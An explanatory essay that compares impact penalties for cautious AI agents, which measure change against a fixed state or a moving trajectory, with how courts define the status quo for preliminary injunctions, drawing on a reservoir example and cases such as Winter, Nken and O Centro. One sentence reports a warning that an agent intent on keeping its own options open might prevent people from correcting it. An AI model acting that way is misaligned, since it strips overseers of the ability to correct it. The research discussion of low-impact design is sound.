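# Should a cautious AI preserve the world's current state or its current trajectory?

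## The question and the terms it needs

A cautious AI agent is a program meant to finish a task while changing as little else as possible. Judges have a similar aim when they issue orders before a trial to stop the parties from making permanent changes while the court works out who is right. In both settings, somebody has to decide what counts as a change by choosing an unchanged version of the world to compare against. The choice is easy if the world would otherwise stay the same, but if it is already changing, there are at least two options, its current state and its current trajectory, and they call for different behaviour.

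A cautious agent takes over the gates and pumps of a reservoir whose level is already falling. It is told to deliver water to a town and disturb nothing else. It could preserve the world's current state by holding the level where it was on the first day, perhaps by closing a gate that farmers downstream depend on. Or it could preserve the world's current trajectory by letting the level fall as it would have without the agent. Both are fair readings of "disturb nothing", and the better one seems to depend on facts that the instruction omits. If engineers are draining the reservoir to repair the dam, holding the level would undermine their work. But if the level is falling because a valve has stuck open and nobody has noticed, preserving the trajectory would waste the town's water.

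AI researchers have worked on this choice for about a decade. Courts have worked on their version of it for much longer and have written at length about their disagreements. The two fields use different words for nearly the same things, so the terms need clarifying first.

### Preliminary injunctions

A lawsuit can last for years, and a woman who sues to save an old building gains little from winning if the owner has already knocked it down. To prevent this, a court can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party before the case is decided, usually until judgment. Federal Rule 65, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, allows one only after notice to the other side. Judges often say the order preserves the status quo, but courts disagree about how to identify the status quo, and scholars disagree about whether preserving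 it is the real purpose.

In US federal courts the standard list of requirements comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The party asking for the order has to show four things:

- it is likely to win the case in the end;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides (the Court's phrase is "balance of equities") tips in its favour;
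- the order would serve the public interest.

Irreparable harm is harm that a final judgment could not put right. A harm can be severe without being irreparable. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a citizen of Cameroon asked to stay in the United States while a court reviewed the government's order to remove him. The Supreme Court accepted that removal is a serious burden but held that it is not irreparable by itself, because people who have been removed can continue their cases from abroad. If they win, the government can help them return and restore their old immigration status.

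*Winter* shows how the four requirements work together. Environmental groups sued the Navy over sonar training off southern California, arguing that it should first have prepared a full statement of the environmental effects. The trial court let the training continue under six restrictions, two of which the Navy contested. One required it to shut off sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a vessel, while the Navy's own rule was 200 yards. The appeals court upheld the restrictions, reasoning that plaintiffs with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and required a likelihood. But it ruled for the Navy because, even if harm to the plaintiffs was likely, the Navy's and the public's interest in realistic training outweighed it. The justices did not decide who was likely to win the underlying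 case.

The majority also thought it relevant that the Navy had trained in those waters for forty years. This matters here because one can describe either outcome as leaving things alone. Refusing the restrictions left a long-running practice unchanged, while granting them would have left the whales undisturbed.

SCOTUSblog reports that in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for eight of the nine justices, treated the four criteria as the general test for preliminary injunctions and repeated that such orders are "extraordinary" and "never awarded as of right". So a court's default is to let events continue. Lower courts still differ over how far strong evidence of harm can make up for a doubtful legal case.

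An injunction is prohibitory if it orders a party not to do something, and mandatory if it orders the party to do something. A judge might forbid the reservoir's operator to open a gate, or order the operator to pump water in. If nothing else is changing, prohibitory injunctions are enough to preserve the present state. But the reservoir's level is falling, so holding it steady could require pumping, and an order to preserve the present state would then be mandatory.

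A stay suspends a lower court's ruling, often while a higher court hears an appeal. In Nken's case, the ruling was an immigration board's removal order. Courts weigh nearly the same four factors for a stay as for an injunction. The Court explained in *Nken* that an injunction directs a person's conduct, whereas a stay temporarily removes the legal authority to act. Chief Justice John Roberts opened the opinion with an older line, "No court can make time stand still", which applies to both stays and injunctions.

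### Impact penalties

Designers of AI agents also face this problem. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward, and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most. It has no incentive to protect anything the reward leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going round is slower. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything worth leaving intact.

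Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had reached the same difficulty by thinking about much more powerful systems. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. The usual remedy is to add prohibitions to the goal, and the list has to grow as the AI's power grows. They proposed to replace the list with a single general term:

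*U = u − μR*

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* measures how much the AI changes the world, and *μ* sets how much that change matters. A term like *μR* is an impact penalty, an amount subtracted from an agent's reward in proportion to how far it moves the world from some baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein bound *u* but not *R*, so that a very high task score cannot make up for an enormous impact.

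Although many changes are improvements, Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are likely to be harmful on average because they disturb a status quo "that may reflect human preferences". For example, people put the vase on the table because they wanted it there. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make the same point more formally in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They split the ideal reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its surroundings, and they regard a penalty on large changes as a rough approximation of the second part.

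The argument works well for vases, but its implications for a reservoir are less clear, because people arrange processes as well as objects. A planned drawdown reflects human preferences as much as a full reservoir does, while a leak reflects no one's preferences. So the main reason for having an impact penalty does not settle whether the penalty should protect states or trajectories.

The penalty also has to take some account of human values. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, called work on side effects "minimalistic value alignment". She said it may be easier to teach an agent a rough rule such as "have a low impact" than to teach it everything people want, but she doubted that anyone could build a useful measure of impact that ignores what people care about. One of her examples, which she credits to Armstrong, is an agent that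 knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody would mind if the water were ordinary, but they might if it were special in some way.

Lindner and colleagues write the penalty in a form that covers most proposals:

*reward = specified reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)*

The designer chooses three parts of the formula. The baseline is the state or course of events with which the actual world is compared. The deviation measure, *d*, turns the difference between the two into a number. The weight, *λ*, sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

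It is hard to choose a measure of deviation because every action alters something, down to the positions of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking millions or even billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their *R* is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of those facts. Because the probabilities are compared in advance, *R* should leave out large effects that no one could have predicted. Their example is an AI that tips a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which they think should not count as high impact.

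The trade-off in setting the weight is simpler, since too low a weight lets the agent break things and too high a weight keeps it from doing anything useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test of a narrower penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, which penalised favours that harmed an absent team. Harm among the test's trap favours dropped from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the general form to language-model agents, measuring each action against a conservative baseline action and adjusting the weight as losses come in. Such work is still fairly unusual. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them,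 and that the literature on penalties developed around simpler reinforcement-learning agents.

### Fixed and moving baselines

In the formula, the baseline corresponds to a court's status quo. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature as penalizing departures from "a baseline state or trajectory", and the choice at the reservoir is between those two. A fixed baseline is the world as it stood at a chosen moment. Legal writers call it static, and AI papers usually call it the starting state. A moving baseline, which legal writers call dynamic, is the world as it would have developed without the act in question. It has several versions, each leaving out a different act.

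Both kinds of baseline appear in the founding papers. Amodei and colleagues first consider penalizing the distance between the present state and an initial one, then suggest comparing the agent's future with the future under a very passive policy. Armstrong and Levinstein use a moving baseline, the world in which the AI fails to switch on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine the start signal travelling down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

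A little algebra shows when the choice matters. Call the state on the first day *s₀*, and call the state that the world would have reached by day *t* without the agent *nₜ*. The fixed baseline is *s₀* and the moving one is *nₜ*. In a still world *nₜ* equals *s₀* every day, so the two baselines produce identical penalties and a designer could use either without noticing the difference. Once the world drifts, they separate:

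| What the agent does | Penalty from a fixed baseline | Penalty from a moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the world reaches *nₜ* | *λ · d(nₜ, s₀)* | 0 |
| Holds the world at *s₀* | 0 | *λ · d(s₀, nₜ)* |

If *d* gives the same distance in both directions, the two non-zero penalties are equal. Each baseline penalizes the agent that the other treats as perfectly cautious, and the penalty grows as the world drifts further from where it started.

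AI researchers mostly count this against the fixed baseline. Amodei and colleagues call it "very naive", because the agent would resist every source of change, including natural processes and other people's actions. Later papers call this behaviour interference. Naiff and Goel (2023) set the fixed baseline aside in *Low-impact agency*, saying that so much stagnation does not seem desirable. This objection holds for the planned drawdown. With the stuck valve, though, the loss of the town's water counts as no change under the moving baseline, so an agent is penalized for saving the water.

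The fixed baseline is also easier to establish, because anyone can measure the reservoir on the first day, but nobody observes what its level would have been without the agent. Courts use fixed baselines too. In *Nken*, the Supreme Court identified the status quo with the state of affairs before the removal order.

Whether a world is changing can depend on how one describes it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation the designer picks. Similarly, a reservoir that drains at a steady rate is changing if the agent records its level but constant if the agent records its outflow. A designer who uses the outflow as a fixed baseline has told the agent, perhaps unintentionally, to let the level fall.

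A judge has to limit what the parties do before knowing who is right, much as a designer has to limit what an agent does before knowing exactly what people want from it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give the closest formal account of the designer's problem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. Their agent must start acting before a human reveals the true objective, and it cannot predict when that will happen. They prove that its best policy in the meantime balances the reward it can expect on average across the possible objectives with its ability to pursue whichever objective the human finally announces. That ability is low wherever the agent has permanently closed off options, so protecting it is somewhat like preventing irreparable harm in court. The match is imperfect, and Turner and colleagues warn that an agent intent on keeping its own options open might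 prevent people from correcting it. They do not mention courts, so the comparison with a judge is an inference, as are most of the lessons that injunctions might offer for AI agents. Still, their result suggests that a cautious agent should protect the ability to carry out a later decision, which could mean holding the water level at one reservoir and letting it fall at another.

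## Deciding what the interim order is meant to protect

If a reservoir is draining, preserving the status quo could mean keeping the water at its current level or letting it continue to fall. To choose, a judge needs to know why a court would issue an order before trial. Judges and scholars have given at least four reasons. An order might keep the parties in the same position relative to each other, limit the damage from a mistaken early ruling, protect the remedies the court may need later, or leave the court as much room as possible to change its mind.

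A judge who wants to preserve the parties' positions has to start by identifying those positions, which means choosing a baseline. For any of the other aims, the judge can decide whether to keep things as they are by comparing what would happen with and without the order.

### Keeping the parties where they are

In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court wrote that an interim order should do no more than "preserve the relative positions of the parties" until trial. Walter Camenisch, a deaf graduate student, had asked the university to pay for a sign-language interpreter, and it had refused. A trial court ordered it to pay while the case went on. Camenisch had graduated by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, so the justices held that the injunction no longer mattered and sent the question of who should pay for the interpreter back for trial.

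That sentence is odd in this case because the trial court's order changed what the university was doing. One could reply that the order preserved something else, such as Camenisch's place as a student who could follow his classes. But then the court has to decide which position to preserve, and the word "relative" gives little guidance.

In 2001, the law professor Thomas Lee argued against making preservation of the status quo the goal of interim orders. Lannetti (2015), in *The "Test"--Or Lack Thereof--For Issuance of Virginia Temporary Injunctions*, recounts his argument and largely agrees with it. English equity courts began to mention the status quo in the nineteenth century, but according to Lee they used it to explain why they issued interim orders and never made it a test that a plaintiff had to pass. American courts did not add a stricter standard for orders that alter the status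 quo until the twentieth century. Lee found that some federal appeals courts treated the status quo as critical and others treated it as irrelevant. Both groups offered little theory for their position and tended to cite their own earlier rulings.

Many courts apply the stricter standard to mandatory injunctions because they assume that an order to act will change the status quo. Lee points out that a competent lawyer can nearly always reword such an order as a prohibition, for example by changing "pump water into the reservoir" to "do not let the level fall below forty metres".

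Sometimes a plaintiff needs to escape the present state. Lannetti borrows an example from Arthur Wolf, another legal scholar, in which hecklers attack peaceful protesters while the police stand by. If the protesters ask a court to order police protection, preserving the present state would mean letting the attacks continue. A federal appeals court said in *Canal Authority v. Callaway* (1974) that a judge must alter the existing state if it is causing irreparable harm, because the aim is to prevent harm and keep a meaningful final decision possible. Richard Posner, an appeals judge known for applying economics to law, wrote more bluntly in 2006 that whether an order would change or preserve an earlier state of affairs is "neither here nor there".

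### Harm that the court causes

The strongest defence of preserving the status quo appeals to the court's responsibility. Judge Murphy made it in the Tenth Circuit's *O Centro Espirita Beneficiente Uniao do Vegetal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a dispute over a church's sacramental tea. He argued that when an order preserves the status quo, any injury comes from one of the parties or another outside cause, whereas an order that changes the parties' relationship causes an injury that "would not have occurred but for the court's intervention", before anyone has proved a case. In his view, the court bears extra responsibility for that injury and should therefore be more hesitant to issue such an order. Murphy added that a plaintiff who was willing to live with the status quo before suing should meet a higher standard to change it.

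The argument relies on the common intuition that causing harm is worse than letting it happen. But Murphy's own test is whether the injury would have occurred without the court, and by that test an order that preserves the status quo can also cause harm. Suppose a judge orders the engineers to stop draining the reservoir, and a month later the damaged dam gives way. The order preserved the water level, but the flood would not have happened without it.

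A judge concerned about harm that courts cause would therefore use a moving baseline, comparing the world under the order with the world that would have followed a refusal. The judge would also be cautious about every injunction, including one that freezes the present state. Murphy's rule agrees with this broader caution only when nothing would have changed without an order, in which case nobody needs one.

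In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Cass Sunstein, a constitutional scholar, argues in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that the justices treated the existing distribution of wealth and legal rights as a natural baseline. They therefore saw a law that disturbed the distribution as partisan interference, and leaving it in place as neutral. But the distribution was partly a product of law, because judges had developed and kept enforcing rules of property and contract that affected how well a baker could bargain with an employer.

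Sunstein was writing about constitutional law, so applying his argument to interim orders at a reservoir is an inference, but it fits closely. The law gives the engineers control of the gates and the farmers a right to a share of the water. If a judge refuses to intervene and a farmer climbs the fence to close a gate, the police will remove the farmer and a court will back them. The farmer's loss then comes partly from the legal system, even though the judge has "preserved the status quo". The reservoir's trajectory also comes partly from the legal system, since the law determines who may set it.

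Sunstein's argument does not show that a judge in a hurry would improve on the existing arrangement. Legislators and earlier courts may have spent years on the rules that produced it, whereas an interim order can follow a few days of argument on a thin record. The risk of mistakes is a fair reason to ask for better evidence before departing from the arrangement, but judges can also make mistakes by preserving it. As Lannetti observes, a wrongly granted injunction restrains the defendant's liberty under threat of punishment, including imprisonment. This applies whether the order is to keep a gate closed or to open one.

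### Explaining the level or the rate

Attachment to the present state may also have psychological causes. Lannetti cites a 2014 article by James Powers, who blames the stricter standard for mandatory injunctions partly on status quo bias, a reluctance to depart from the current arrangement. Powers also blames omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act.

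*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they think so, they owe an explanation of why the present value can't be improved in either direction. Without one, there is reason to suspect bias. The paper's main example is human intelligence, and it does not discuss injunctions or baselines for AI agents, so what follows extends the test.

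A fixed baseline preserves the reservoir's level, so anyone who wants to hold it at forty metres should explain why both thirty-nine and forty-one would be worse. A moving baseline preserves the rate of change, so anyone who wants the level to keep falling by ten centimetres a day should explain why both five and fifteen would be worse. The rate needs as much justification as the level, even though letting events run can seem more neutral than holding them still.

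Bostrom and Ord add a second version of the test for cases where an outside force is already changing the quantity. Suppose a dry spell speeds up the fall to fifteen centimetres a day, and those who favour the old trajectory agree to open a feeder channel to bring it back to ten. When the rain returns, the level would fall by only five centimetres a day if the channel stayed open. If they would now rather leave it open, and not just because closing it is troublesome, they seem to prefer five to ten. In that case, they had no good reason to object to opening the channel before the dry spell.

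There can be good reasons to keep a particular water level or drainage rate. Bostrom and Ord accept that the disruption caused by a change can be a reason not to make it, and farmers may have planted crops that depend on the present level. The engineers may have chosen their rate because draining faster could make the wet banks collapse, while draining slower would push the repair into the flood season. The leak's rate has no similar explanation, because it depends on where the valve happened to jam. So the test separates the planned drawdown from the leak, which neither kind of baseline can do by itself.

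The test has less force against a judge who makes no claim about which level is best. Such a judge can say that the evidence is poor but will be better in six months, and that some changes made in the meantime would be hard to undo. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on facts about mistakes and reversibility, and the theories that start from those facts don't need a status quo.

### Limiting the damage from a mistaken ruling

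John Leubsdorf, a law professor, made the cost of mistakes the centre of his theory in 1978. A court that rules early can go wrong in two ways. It can refuse an order to a plaintiff who turns out to be right, or it can impose one on a defendant who turns out to be right. Leubsdorf wanted courts to minimize the irreparable loss of legal rights to be expected from these errors. Posner turned the idea into a formula in a 1986 opinion. A court should grant the injunction if

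*P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>*

Here *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win after a full hearing, *H<sub>p</sub>* is the irreparable harm the plaintiff would suffer without the injunction, and *H<sub>d</sub>* is the irreparable harm the defendant would suffer with it. In *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (2023), Brooks finds a near consensus among scholars in favour of this rule, though he rejects it himself.

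Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and would suffer a harm of 100 without the order. If the order would harm the defendant by 50, the court should compare 0.4 × 100 = 40 with 0.6 × 50 = 30 and grant it. If the order would harm the defendant by 80, the comparison is 40 with 48, and the court should refuse. The answer changes when the defendant's harm reaches about 67.

Rearranging the formula gives the probability that a plaintiff needs:

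*P > H<sub>d</sub> / (H<sub>p</sub> + H<sub>d</sub>)*

With harms of 100 and 50, a one-in-three chance of winning is enough, because a wrongful refusal would do twice as much harm as a wrongful grant. This is hard to reconcile with *Winter*, which requires the plaintiff to be likely to win. Lannetti would make that requirement explicit for Virginia's courts by demanding more than a 50% chance of success and more than a 50% chance of irreparable harm before trial. Under his test, the plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning loses in both examples.

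Posner's rule needs only estimates of what would happen with the order and without it, so it works the same way whether the reservoir is full, falling or dry. Its formula doesn't include the status quo, whereas an impact penalty can't be calculated until someone has chosen a baseline.

Still, deciding what counts as "harm" can require a baseline. If an injunction delays the dam repair, the town has lost nothing yet compared with today's cracked dam, but it has lost a good deal compared with the repaired dam it would have had by spring. The delay might therefore count as a harm or merely as a missed benefit. Brooks discusses an argument by Douglas Lichtman that judges tend to label some effects as benefits to one side and then leave them out. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, avoids part of this problem by counting lost benefits too, and notes that harm can be assessed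 against several possible baselines.

The quantities are also less precise than they look in the formula. Bray quotes an objection from Douglas Laycock, a leading scholar of legal remedies. Laycock thinks the formula is useful for showing how the factors relate to each other, but argues that its variables cannot have single values even in theory, since they "stand for ranges of possible developments", with the probabilities changing along each range. In the example above, a judge might know only that the order would harm the defendant by between 50 and 80. The formula would favour granting the order at 50 but refusing it at 80.

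An economist might suggest using the average, 65, which makes the comparison 40 against 39, a margin too small to trust much. Averages can also mislead when the size of the harm depends on who is right. If the crack in the dam is serious, the engineers are more likely to win, and a delay would also do more damage. Multiplying an average probability by an average harm would then understate the harm of wrongly stopping them. Laycock would have judges weigh the factors in words, for example by calling a case strong, weak or wholly uncertain, and a harm repairable in kind or not. This better reflects what judges know, but it helps them less in close cases.

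### Keeping later remedies available

Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, calls the injunction a "hold in place" order that stops the parties from undermining the remedies the court might award at the end of the case. He complains that federal courts increasingly use it to speed up their decision about who is legally right.

Bray's later article distinguishes three functions of an injunction. An injunction can protect the court's remedial options, such as by stopping a defendant from selling a disputed pet or exporting a disputed Vermeer. It can preview the final decision, which tells the parties how the judge is thinking and may persuade them to settle. It can also accelerate the decision, but Bray considers this unnecessary because a court can combine the injunction hearing with the trial. Previewing and accelerating the decision depend almost entirely on predicting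 the merits correctly, while protecting remedies depends much less on that prediction.

To decide whether to protect a remedy, Bray's judge considers which remedy might disappear without an order, how much irreparable loss would follow for the plaintiff and others, and how likely the court is to need that remedy. For example, if a company is about to publish a rival's trade secret, an order forbidding publication will be useless once the secret is out. The judge then estimates the irreparable harm the order itself would cause. The merits matter only because they affect the probabilities, although Bray would turn away a plaintiff who cannot raise a serious legal question. If the defendant posts a bond large enough to cover the plaintiff's losses, there may be no irreparable harm left to prevent.

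Bray wants to "hold in place" the set of remedies, not a fixed baseline. The parties can change a great deal during the lawsuit without threatening those remedies. He tells judges not to hunt for every possible harm, and to do nothing if the ordinary course of the lawsuit will protect their remedies well enough. He also proposes time limits and regular chances to learn from new evidence.

Brooks shares the concern with reversibility but distrusts any weighing of harms. He thinks lawmakers have already weighed them, so a judge who estimates the merits and then asks which outcome would do more harm is counting the same values twice. His example is *Comanche Nation v. United States* (2005), where one tribe sued to stop the federal government from approving another tribe's casino. The court said the legal questions deserved more thought later, but blocked approval because the risk of crime and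 the Comanches' loss of regulatory authority outweighed the other tribe's lost income. Brooks argues that after a full trial, the result would have depended on a treaty and some regulations, not on whether the casino was a good idea.

He would replace irreparable harm with option value, the room that a decision leaves the court to reverse course. For each choice, the judge estimates what share of its effects will have become irreversible by the time of the final decision. Call that share *Ω<sub>A</sub>* if the court grants the order and *Ω<sub>B</sub>* if it refuses. With *P* now standing for the chance that the court will favour the order after a full hearing, it should grant the order if

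*P × Ω<sub>B</sub> > (1 − P) × Ω<sub>A</sub>*

Brooks applies this to a prisoner who asks for a stay of execution shortly before he is due to die. He has a new argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that she will accept it in a year's time. If she grants the stay, some effects will build up gradually. For instance, a tenth of the extra cost of imprisonment over ten years will fall in the first year. But the prisoner could still be executed later. Brooks supposes that 5% of the effects of granting the stay will be irreversible after a year, compared with 100% of the effects of refusing it. Multiplying each share by the chance that the decision proves wrong gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for refusing and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for granting, so she should grant the stay even though she expects to rule against him.

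When both choices lock in their effects at the same rate, the two shares cancel and the judge should side with whoever is more likely to be right. Brooks illustrates this with a lawsuit over Yogi, a black bear whose neighbours wanted him gone. A few months in the wrong home would account for about the same fraction of the total effects whichever way the court ruled. The shares also cancel after a final judgment, when both equal one, and the formula becomes the ordinary rule that the side with the better case wins.

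Brooks's formula depends on treating the two possible mistakes as equally bad. He defends this by arguing that a judge's job is to follow the law, so any departure from it counts the same. But he stipulates the 5% in his example, and he admits that a real judge would have to decide how much an execution matters compared with a prison budget. That is a value judgment, though he says it is a milder one, because the judge can agree that an execution matters more than money without deciding whether it is good or bad. This seems right for executions, but it is less clear for a reservoir, where deciding how much weight to give a drowned village or a dead orchard is a large part of deciding who was harmed.

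### Applying the purposes to a falling reservoir

Suppose farmers sue to stop the engineers from draining the reservoir for a dam repair. The trial is six months away, and the farmers have a 40% chance of winning.

A judge who follows *Camenisch* has to describe the parties' positions in order to preserve them, and there is more than one fair way to do so. If the farmers' position is that they have forty metres of water behind the dam, the judge should stop the draining. If their position is that they draw on whatever water is there while the engineers run the gates, the judge should let the level fall. The aim of preserving positions doesn't determine which description the judge should use.

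A judge who follows Leubsdorf and Posner can skip that question and estimate the harms. A lost harvest may count for little, since money could compensate for it. The farmers would do better to show that some of them will go bankrupt before the trial. The engineers might show that the crack will grow. The judge can also compare other orders, such as one that halves the draining rate, which would preserve neither the state nor the trajectory.

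Option protection can require the judge to let the process run or to stop it, depending on what would become permanent. Some invented figures for Brooks's formula show how:

| Situation | Irreversible share if draining continues | Irreversible share if the court stops it | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter rain will refill the reservoir, but the crack is growing | 20% | 60% | 0.08 against 0.36 | Let it drain |
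| The reservoir holds the last population of a fish, and the crack is stable | 90% | 10% | 0.36 against 0.06 | Stop the draining |

The farmers' legal case is equally strong in both situations, and in both the judge wants to keep a later decision possible. But the judge protects the trajectory when the crack is growing and the current state when the fish are at risk. Bray's method would probably lead to the same two orders, though he would also ask how much the dam and the fish are worth.

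The best way to keep options open may be to preserve neither the current state nor the current trajectory. If the fish can survive in thirty metres of water, and the engineers can begin their repair at that depth, the judge could let the level fall to thirty metres and hold it there until the trial. An AI agent with an impact penalty based on the water level would lose reward for doing this under either baseline, because thirty metres is neither where the reservoir started nor where it was heading.

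## Choosing the date: the last state nobody contested

Many courts give weight to the status quo, whether or not scholars think it a sensible aim, so they need a date to define it. American courts generally look further back than the day the plaintiff files the lawsuit, although that would be the simplest choice because nobody can dispute when it was. They often quote a treatise on federal procedure, which defines the status quo as the "last peaceable uncontested status existing between the parties before the dispute developed".

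### Acting before the court can

If courts used the filing date, a defendant could gain by moving quickly. Engineers who expected a lawsuit could empty half the reservoir in a week, before the farmers sued, and the judge would then preserve it half empty.

Douglas (1943), writing for Missouri's Supreme Court in *State Ex Inf. McKittrick v. American Insurance*, traced the rule to a time when an interim injunction could prevent an act but not undo one. People who expected an injunction would "race with the law" to finish first. In one Pennsylvania dispute over coal mine royalties, a landlord repeatedly tore up the tramway his tenant used to ship coal, and he had just finished demolishing it for the third time when the injunction reached him. The trial judge withdrew the order because there was nothing left to prevent. The appeals court said it would restore things, as far as possible, to how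 they were before the landlord acted. A later Pennsylvania decision made this a general rule, under which a wrongdoer cannot hide behind "a suddenly or secretly changed status".

Oregon's Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a man who sold his car-repair business for $120,000, half of it for a promise not to compete in the county for ten years. Two years later he opened a new shop there. Bryson (1978) pointed out in *State ex rel. McKinley Automotive, Inc. v. Oldham* that most plaintiffs ask for an injunction after the defendant has already started doing what they object to. If the status quo were whatever existed on the filing date, the seller could have kept his shop open until the end of the case because he opened it before anyone sued.

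Looking further back also helps when both sides have acted. Tanner Motor Livery had been an Avis licensee in southern California since 1947. In May 1962 Avis announced that it was ending Tanner's licences over unpaid fees, and in August an Avis subsidiary started a rival business there. Tanner denied being in default and kept operating. By the time Avis sued in October, two companies were renting out cars in the territory as Avis. The federal appeals court chose the earlier state, in which Tanner was the licensee and both companies were profiting, but said this was a principle to guide judges, not a rigid rule. Syfert, a legal website that reprints the decision, lists 92 cases that cite the page defining the status quo, some as recent as September 2026.

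Under this rule, a court that makes the landlord rebuild the tramway preserves the status quo, even though it changes how things stand that day.

A fixed baseline for an AI agent has the same weakness as the filing date if the designer measures it when the agent is switched on. An official who wants the farmers to have less water could lower the reservoir the night before, and the agent would protect the lower level. The designer could copy the courts and use an earlier state, but only if someone had recorded that state and knew which later changes people disputed. This comparison is an inference from the legal cases.

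### The sacramental tea

Judge Murphy's argument about the harm that courts cause, described earlier, comes from a case that was also about dates. Members of the União do Vegetal church drink hoasca, a tea brewed from two Brazilian plants, as a sacrament. One of the plants contains DMT, a hallucinogen that federal drug law and a United Nations treaty restrict.

According to the petition that Clement, Keisler and colleagues filed with the Supreme Court for the government in *Gonzales v. O Centro*, the church received fourteen shipments labeled "herbal tea extract" between 1995 and 1998. In May 1999 customs inspectors intercepted three more drums and found DMT in them. The government then searched the home of the American church's president, Jeffrey Bronfman, and seized about thirty gallons of tea.

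The church sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a 1993 law that forbids the federal government to substantially burden religious practice unless it can prove that the burden is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The trial judge found the evidence about evenly balanced on whether the tea endangered church members and whether it might reach recreational users. Since the government had to prove its case, he ordered it to let the church use the tea until trial.

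Whether that injunction preserved the status quo depended on the date. Before the seizure the members were worshipping with their tea, and afterwards the government was enforcing the drug laws against them. A panel of three judges chose the earlier period, and all thirteen judges of the Tenth Circuit then reheard the case. They voted on two questions:

| Judges | Apply a stricter test to orders that alter the status quo? | Uphold this injunction? |
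|---|---|---|
| Murphy, Ebel, Kelly, O'Brien, Hartz | Yes | No |
| McConnell, Tymkovich | Yes | Yes |
| Seymour, Tacha, Porfilio, Henry, Briscoe, Lucero | No | Yes |

So seven judges kept the stricter test, but eight upheld the injunction. The stricter test requires a plaintiff to make a strong showing on both the likelihood of success and the balance of harms. In other cases, a plaintiff in that circuit could sometimes get an injunction by raising only a serious legal question, if the remaining factors were favourable.

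Murphy, joined by six colleagues on this point, held that the status quo was the enforcement of the drug laws. He relied heavily on the church's secrecy. Its import forms never mentioned hoasca or DMT. Bronfman had written to members that people should not talk publicly about the ceremonies or who attended them. When the church tried to grow the plants in the United States, it said it brought them in "clandestinely", and it had members sign confidentiality agreements. In Murphy's view, the uncontested status could include only what the parties did openly, and the church had appeared in public to obey the law. He wrote that if one party prevents a contest by hiding important facts, the court should determine the status quo as of the time when everyone knew or should have known those facts.

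Judge Seymour, writing for six of the Tenth Circuit's judges, saw "two plausible status quos". The church had been practising its religion, and just before the lawsuit the government had been enforcing the drug laws. Granting the injunction would disrupt the enforcement, while refusing it would disrupt the religious practice. Each side also contested what the other was doing, so she found it hard to call either status quo peaceable and uncontested. Seymour thought the court should compare the harms instead. The church was already suffering a serious loss, whereas the government had shown only risks and could resume enforcement if it won at trial. Murphy replied that a later victory would not cure anyone the tea had harmed in the meantime.

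Judge McConnell, who was in both majorities, agreed with Murphy about the status quo and argued more fully for looking for it in the period before the dispute. He argued that both parties had at least tacitly consented to that state of affairs before either had a reason to manoeuvre. Once a lawsuit is likely, a defendant who expects to lose some land may exhaust it, or even ruin it out of spite. A plaintiff may seek an injunction mainly to make the defendant pay to escape it. McConnell also thought past tolerance was useful evidence, because someone who has put up with a situation for years will struggle to show that it is urgently harmful.

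McConnell also made the psychological argument that people usually feel the loss of something they have more keenly than the lack of something they only hoped for. He cited a study in which duck hunters would pay an average of $247 for the right to keep a wetland undeveloped, but would demand $1,044 to give up that right if they already had it.

These reasons favour different dates in the church's case. The government could not have consented to shipments it did not know about, so the arguments from consent and tolerance support Murphy. But the church's members had grown used to their sacrament over several years and would presumably have felt its loss equally whether or not customs officers knew about it. If attachment is what matters, the secret practice has a good claim to protection.

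McConnell still voted to uphold the injunction because he thought the church could pass even the stricter test. In his view, the church had a proven interest in practising its religion, while the government had only uncertain evidence. Judge Hartz, also on the Tenth Circuit, agreed with Murphy about the status quo but thought the church would probably lose at trial. He doubted that the wording of the test mattered much, because he expected trial judges to keep reaching the results they thought fair and appeals courts generally to affirm them.

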